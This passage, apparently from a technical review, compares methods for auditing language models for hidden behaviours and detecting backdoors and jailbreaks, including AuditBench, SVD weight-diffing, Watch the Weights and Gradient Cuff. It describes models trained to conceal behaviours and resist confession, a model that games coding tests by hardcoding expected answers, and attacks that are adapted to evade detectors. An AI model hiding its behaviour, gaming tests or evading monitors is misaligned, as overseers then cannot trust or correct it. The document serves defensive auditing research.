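White-box tools helped only on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that learned the behaviour from documents and had mild anti-confession training. On models that learned it from example conversations and had the same mild training, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. On models with KTO training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points for those trained on documents and 3.8 for those trained on conversations.

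The best black-box tool, text completion with a helper, also worked much better on models that had learned their behaviour from documents than on those trained on conversations. It found 86.6% of the document-trained behaviours after mild anti-confession training and 82.6% after KTO. Its overall rate across the four groups of 14 models was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on the conversation-trained models. Models that learned a behaviour from documents may reveal it easily when asked to continue a document.

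The hardest models to audit were trained with both example conversations and KTO. On these, the average success rate was 22.2%, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best tool did 2.1 points better. Nobody knows which group of models most resembles one that develops a hidden behaviour in ordinary training, so the black-box tools' large lead may not hold in real audits.

The best tool also varied between behaviours. One behaviour was expressing scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. On a document-trained version, the agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with the sparse autoencoder, 14 with the activation oracle, and 15 with either prefilling or text completion and a helper. For the behaviour of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, no white-box tool helped. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one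 version and 14 on another when it had the model write user messages and used a helper. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which showed the agent what condition to test.

The five white-box tools read or change activations, which takes only forward passes, so none of them computes a gradient during the audit. Training a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle normally takes backpropagation, but the auditor can use one that someone else trained. The agent also had no tool for fine-tuning the model or for gradient-based prompt search. AuditBench therefore compares prompting to activation access, and does not show whether gradients would help.

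Limited-parameter finetuning, which uses gradients, distinguished seven AuditBench models from their base model. This result is not comparable to the AuditBench agent's, because Kane and colleagues chose training examples related to each hidden behaviour, while the agent has to work out the behaviour from scratch.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

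Sometimes the agent hardly uses a tool it is given. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Text completion with a helper reliably revealed some document-trained behaviours, but without a helper the agent succeeded on these in only about 15% of runs. When the agent used prefilling, it often started the answer with words the model would probably have written anyway.

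A noisy tool can also distract the agent. With Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of these runs its questions followed up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. This helped it find the habit of deferring to users, in 41 of 64 runs compared with 17 with chat alone, but it found the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37 runs compared with 60. Honesty steering often produced false confessions, which the agent then spent time investigating.

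Even with the right evidence, the agent may not work out what it means. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder gave the agent features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for cheating. The agent also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described one model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, and the agent mistook this enthusiasm for flattery.

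The success rates therefore measure a tool together with the agent that uses it. Better agents might get more from the activation tools, and the results with helper models already show how much presentation matters. The researchers improved their tools by testing them on 12 of the 56 models. The published averages seem to include these 12, which may slightly favour the tools over plain chat.

### Comparing weights and predictions with the base model

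AuditBench's white-box tools examine only the fine-tuned model, although an auditor may also have the original. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which an agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the training much more accurately than an agent that could only prompt the model.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at ICML 2026, compares on AuditBench two other ways to use the original model. One uses the difference in weights, and the other the difference in predictions.

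The weight method is singular value decomposition (SVD) with rank truncation. Subtract a weight matrix of the original model from the fine-tuned one, and call the difference D. SVD writes D as a sum of simple matrices in order of size:

D = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one input direction, v, and produces one output direction, u, with strength σ. The first term has the largest strength, σ₁. The auditor truncates D to its first term, adds that term to the original matrix, does the same for the other matrices, and questions the resulting model. AuditBench models contain one rank-64 adapter for the behaviour and another for the anti-confession training, so D can have up to 128 terms.

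*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* reports that truncating the SVD of the weight difference can keep the hidden behaviour while removing the training against confession. Suppose the behaviour adds a term of strength 3 and the concealment adds a term of strength 1, and the two terms have perpendicular input directions and perpendicular output directions. Keeping only the strongest term then preserves the behaviour and discards the concealment. If the concealment had a strength of 4, truncation would keep the concealment instead. A developer who trained a model very hard to hide something might therefore defeat the method.

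The prediction method, adversarial decoding, exaggerates the difference between the two models' logits while the fine-tuned model writes. A simple version adds α times the difference to each fine-tuned logit:

new logit = fine-tuned logit + α(fine-tuned logit − base logit)

In the invented baking example from the section on prompts, fine-tuning lowered the logit for "Monday" by 0.2, to 13.8, and raised the logit for "cake" by 3.1, to 4.1. With α = 4, "Monday" gets 13.0 and "cake" gets 16.5. The model would then write "cake", although that word's ordinary probability was only 47 in a million.

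Rank truncation did substantially better than earlier methods on the models trained on documents, but it was near the baseline on those trained on conversations. Adversarial decoding matched rank truncation, and it also worked without the original model, by comparing the fine-tuned model with itself under a safety prompt. Access to the weights therefore gave no clear advantage here. Although the paper calls adversarial decoding black-box, it needs token probabilities, and an interface that shows only the top few tokens would hide changes like the one for "cake". Neither method uses backpropagation.

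Two other studies found little benefit from reading internals. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) had a language model describe the differences between two models' outputs. This did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and usually described the differences more abstractly. Sun and colleagues tested whether access to both models' weights could help an auditor improve the first step of Localize-and-Detect, which looks for the tampered task. Differences in attention activations and hidden states did no better at this than differences in token probabilities.

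Internal access may be more useful for catching a backdoor while somebody is using it. *Watch the Weights* also applies SVD to the weight differences, but uses the strongest directions to monitor the running model. An informal post about the method, *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring*, explains that the largest terms tend to correspond to behaviours learned in fine-tuning. The monitor measures the cosine between the model's activations and these directions for each request. Close alignment suggests that the request has triggered one of the new behaviours.

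The monitor needs both sets of weights and the activations, but no gradients or examples of the trigger. On models with a backdoor that bypassed their safety training, it stopped up to 100% of attacks with a false positive rate below 1.2%. It also detected questions about topics that a model had supposedly unlearned, with up to 95.42% accuracy. The method can also give an auditor clues before anyone uses a trigger. In commercial models, it revealed that training had focused on marketing strategies and on writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

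### A probe for insecure-code training

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment Across Language Model Families* (Syed, 2026) looks for signs of this effect in the activations of four models with 1 to 3 billion weights.

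He trained each model on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, then ran the original and the fine-tuned version on the same 115 prompts. The direction v is the fine-tuned version's average activation minus the original's. To classify a new activation, the auditor measures how far it lies along v and compares that distance with a threshold. In the final layer, this separated the two versions' activations with 99.6% accuracy for all four models, which is consistent with one error in 230.

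That figure is weaker evidence about detection than it seems, because Syed calculated v and measured the accuracy on the same prompts. More importantly, the probe distinguishes a fine-tuned model from its original, but an auditor already knows which is which and needs to distinguish harmful fine-tuning from harmless.

Syed included one control for this, a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on secure code. Its own direction separated it from the original model with 50.0% accuracy, no better than guessing, and an effect size of 0.0. Because that direction joins the two models' average activations, an effect size of 0.0 means that training on secure code left the average practically unchanged. This is surprising, since the training settings were the same as for the insecure code. An adapter that had failed to load would give the same result, so the control needs repeating. Even if the result is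 right, a single clean model without a false alarm is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 95%.

There is better evidence that the direction affects behaviour. Syed counted answers that contained unrequested code or referred to insecure code. Subtracting v from the activations reduced the count from 70 to 32 of 115 for Qwen and from 83 to 32 for Llama. On three of the four models, random directions of the same length had less than half the effect. However, many of these answers may have been odd but harmless, so the count is only a rough measure of misalignment.

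The probe is cheap. It takes one forward pass per prompt on each model, and no backpropagation.

### Estimated and exact gradients for jailbreak prompts

The experiments so far provide little evidence about whether an estimated gradient can replace an exact one. Detecting jailbreak prompts, which trick a model into answering a request it would normally refuse, allows a partial comparison.

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, use an estimated gradient length to detect these prompts. They define the refusal loss as the probability that the model does not refuse, and judge refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". The detector works in two steps:

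1. Sample ten answers to the prompt. Reject it if more than half are refusals.
2. Draw ten random directions. For each one, add a small multiple (0.02) of it to the embedding of every token in the prompt, sample ten more answers, and calculate a one-sided slope of the refusal loss. Multiply each direction by its slope and add up the results. If the total is longer than a threshold, reject the prompt.

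The whole procedure takes up to 110 answers per prompt. The researchers chose the threshold to meet a target false positive rate on ordinary prompts. They then tested the detector on six kinds of jailbreak. The next table gives the percentage of jailbreak prompts caught, followed by the percentage of ordinary prompts wrongly rejected.

| Detector | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 alone | 69.8 / 1.2 | 29.6 / 0.8 |
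| Both steps, 1% target | 79.7 / 1.2 | 53.6 / 1.0 |
| Both steps, 5% target | 88.3 / 2.2 | 74.3 / 3.4 |
| LLaMA-Guard, a trained safety classifier | 76.0 / 4.0 | 77.3 / 4.0 |

The second step clearly helps, but it may not be measuring a gradient. Suppose the model refuses a prompt 20% of the time and small changes to the embeddings don't affect that rate, so the true gradient is zero. The refusal rate measured over ten answers has a standard deviation of 0.126, and the difference between two such rates has a standard deviation of 0.179. Dividing that by 0.02 gives a typical slope of about 9. A prompt that the model never refuses gives a slope of zero.

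The estimated length therefore rises whenever the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, even if the loss is flat. The estimate could still be a good detector, because a jailbreak often leaves a model in that state. One could test this explanation by sampling 110 answers to the unchanged prompt and rejecting the prompt if more than a few are refusals. If this detected jailbreaks equally well, the perturbations would be unnecessary.

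Gradient Cuff samples text and matches phrases, and neither step is differentiable, so it can't be run with exact gradients. The other detectors in the 2024 experiments don't use exact gradients either. The nearest comparison is in *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (Chen, 2026), written by one of Gradient Cuff's developers. It tests Gradient Cuff and Token Highlighter, which uses exact gradients, on Vicuna-7B with six attacks, four of which were also in the 2024 experiments.

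Token Highlighter uses a different loss, the negative log probability that the model begins its answer with "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." Backpropagation gives the gradient of this loss with respect to each token's embedding. The tokens with the largest gradients have the most influence on whether the model agrees to help. Token Highlighter shrinks their embeddings before the model answers.

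Chen reports that Token Highlighter and Gradient Cuff both made attacks much less successful while keeping the quality of ordinary answers about the same. Token Highlighter needed much less computation because it does not generate many extra answers. But it changes prompts instead of rejecting them, so it has no false positive rate to compare with Gradient Cuff's. The two methods also use different losses, so the comparison cannot measure how much accuracy is lost by estimating the gradient.

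A fairer test would estimate Token Highlighter's own gradients with forward passes. Its loss uses a fixed sentence, so the loss has no sampling noise. With 50 random directions for each token, a prompt of 20 tokens would take 2,000 forward passes, while the exact gradients take one forward and one backward pass. The estimates might still be good enough to find the most influential tokens.

An auditor who searches for prompts only with exact gradients could also overestimate how well Gradient Cuff detects attacks. In the 2024 experiments, which tested six attacks, Gradient Cuff caught 89.2% of the prompts on Vicuna from GCG, which uses gradients to choose a string of tokens to add to a request. It caught only 69.4% of those from PAIR and 57.0% of those from TAP, two attacks in which a language model rewrites the request using only the target's answers. When the attacker adapted PAIR to Gradient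 Cuff, the share caught fell to 35.6%.

### Tracing behaviour to training examples

An auditor who finds a harmful answer may want to know which training examples caused it. Influence functions estimate how much an answer would change if one training example had slightly more weight. Let g_b be the gradient of the loss on training example b, g_q the gradient of the model's output on a question q, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For N training examples, the influence is

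−(1/N) g_q · H⁻¹g_b

The inverse of H accounts for how the rest of the training would counteract the change. For a large model, H is far too big to invert directly, and most methods also need a new gradient for every question.

In *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, Ma and Nyarko (2025) move the gradient calculations into a preparation stage. They start from the trained weights, give example b slightly more weight in the loss, and train for a few hundred steps. They then return to the original weights and repeat the training with b given slightly less weight. The difference between the two resulting models' outputs on a question estimates b's influence on the output.

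The final measurement is much like the two-point estimator, except that its direction comes from training instead of a random draw, so one pair of forward passes is enough.

The method needs only forward passes when someone asks a question, but preparing it requires backpropagation. With two runs of 200 steps per example, preparing 1,000 training examples would take 400,000 backpropagations. For a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, storing the two weight changes for a single example would take 28 gigabytes. The researchers also describe a version that stores one change and reverses it, which halves both the storage and the training but adds some bias.

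Ma and Nyarko tested the method on a network with 110,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits. They used the influence estimates to predict the outputs of networks retrained on random subsets of the data. The predictions had a correlation of 0.49 with the actual outputs, at least as good as existing methods. For the effect of removing a single example, the correlation was only 0.022. This was also at least as good as the other methods, but it is too low to identify the example behind a particular answer. The experiment does not show whether the method would work on a language model.

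### The first gradient step on insecure code

Exact gradients might reveal a dangerous fine-tuning job before it has any visible effect. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) measured the first step of training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code.

One experiment used questions unrelated to code, each paired with a misaligned answer and an aligned one. The margin is the average log probability of the misaligned answers minus that of the aligned ones, so a higher margin means a stronger lean towards misalignment. The experiment compared the gradient of this margin with the first update that the Adam optimizer would make when training on the insecure code.

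The cosine between them was 0.0192, so the first step already raised the margin. The cosine for a random direction was 0.0000029, about 6,600 times smaller, so a random change to the weights would almost never reveal this effect.

But the cosine does not work as a way to flag harmful data. The first step on harmless chat had a cosine of 0.0233, higher than for insecure code. The cosine was higher still, at 0.0316, for insecure code whose prompts no longer matched its answers. Every direction that came from real text raised the margin, and Nadaf does not establish why. An auditor who compared insecure code only with a random direction would find the result alarming, but by the same standard would have to flag ordinary chat data too.

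A more careful comparison used two sets of the same vulnerable code, one presented as material for a security course. The first step on the ordinary insecure code raised the margin about 7% more than the first step on the course version, and the difference was positive for 69% of the 75 groups of prompts. Random variation between the groups is very unlikely to explain this. But the effect is small, and detecting it requires a harmless version of the training data, which an auditor would rarely have.

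The difference did not appear in the models' answers either. After 375 steps, a language model judged 1.8% to 5.2% of answers from the models trained on insecure code to be misaligned, and 4.5% to 8.0% of answers from those trained on the educational version. The first step did predict on which groups of prompts the margin would later rise most, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. According to Nadaf, this mostly reflects how easily the margin moves on each group, whatever the training data.

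Measuring the effect without backpropagation would take a lot of compute. An auditor could compare slopes along random directions, as suggested above for fragile models. If the gradients of the training loss and the margin have a cosine of 0.0192, the auditor would need roughly 26,000 directions, or more than 100,000 forward passes, to get a standard error of about a third of the true value. Detecting a 7% difference between datasets would probably take many more. The auditor could instead use a provider's fine-tuning interface, where the provider runs the backpropagation, to train briefly on the data and measure the margin before and after. The interface would have to return the probabilities of chosen answers.

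In the same study, activations were more useful than weight gradients for preventing the misalignment. Nadaf had the model read identical answers after two different system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. He derived a small set of directions from the differences in activations, which required only forward passes. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Removing random directions from the activations had no effect, nor did removing the derived directions from the weight gradient. However, the successful intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, and all the results come from one model.

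### Access, errors and cost

The table lists the methods in this section. The error rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The user needs to run backpropagation only for the methods in the last three rows, and for data attribution only during preparation.

| Method | Access needed | What it detects | Error rates or main result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat alone (AuditBench) | Text | An unknown hidden behaviour | Finds 35.5%; no clean models tested | 25,000 tokens from the agent |
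| Text completion with a helper | Text, without chat formatting | An unknown hidden behaviour | Finds 58.0%; no clean models tested | The same, plus many sampled texts |
| AuditBench's white-box tools | Activations | An unknown hidden behaviour | Better than chat on one of four model groups | The same, plus forward passes; some need a trained helper network |
| Adversarial decoding | Token probabilities | Behaviour added by fine-tuning | About as good as rank truncation | Two forward passes per token |
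| Rank truncation | Both sets of weights | Behaviour added by fine-tuning | Good on document-trained models, near baseline on others | One SVD per matrix, then questioning |
| Localize-and-Detect | Token probabilities | Planted content on one task | Right task for 56 of 108 models; 1 of 30 clean models flagged | 4,229 prompts, then 540 sampled answers |
| *Watch the Weights* | Both sets of weights, activations | Use of a backdoor | Stops up to 100%; under 1.2% false positives | One SVD per matrix, then a check on each request |
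| Insecure-code probe | Both models' activations | A shift from the original model | 99.6% separation; one clean control | 115 forward passes per model |
| Gradient Cuff | Prompt embeddings, sampled answers | Jailbreak prompts | Catches 74.3% to 88.3%; 2.2% to 3.4% false positives | Up to 110 answers per prompt |
| Token Highlighter | Gradients for the prompt embeddings | Tokens that drive compliance | Reduces successful attacks; rejects no prompts | One forward and one backward pass, then the answer |
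| Forward-only data attribution | Weights, training data, gradients in preparation | Influential training examples | Correlation of 0.49 for subsets, 0.022 for single examples | Hundreds of training steps per example, then two forward passes per question |
| First-step comparison | Weight gradients, training data | A lean towards misalignment | Harmless chat scores higher than insecure code | One gradient for the data and one for the margin |
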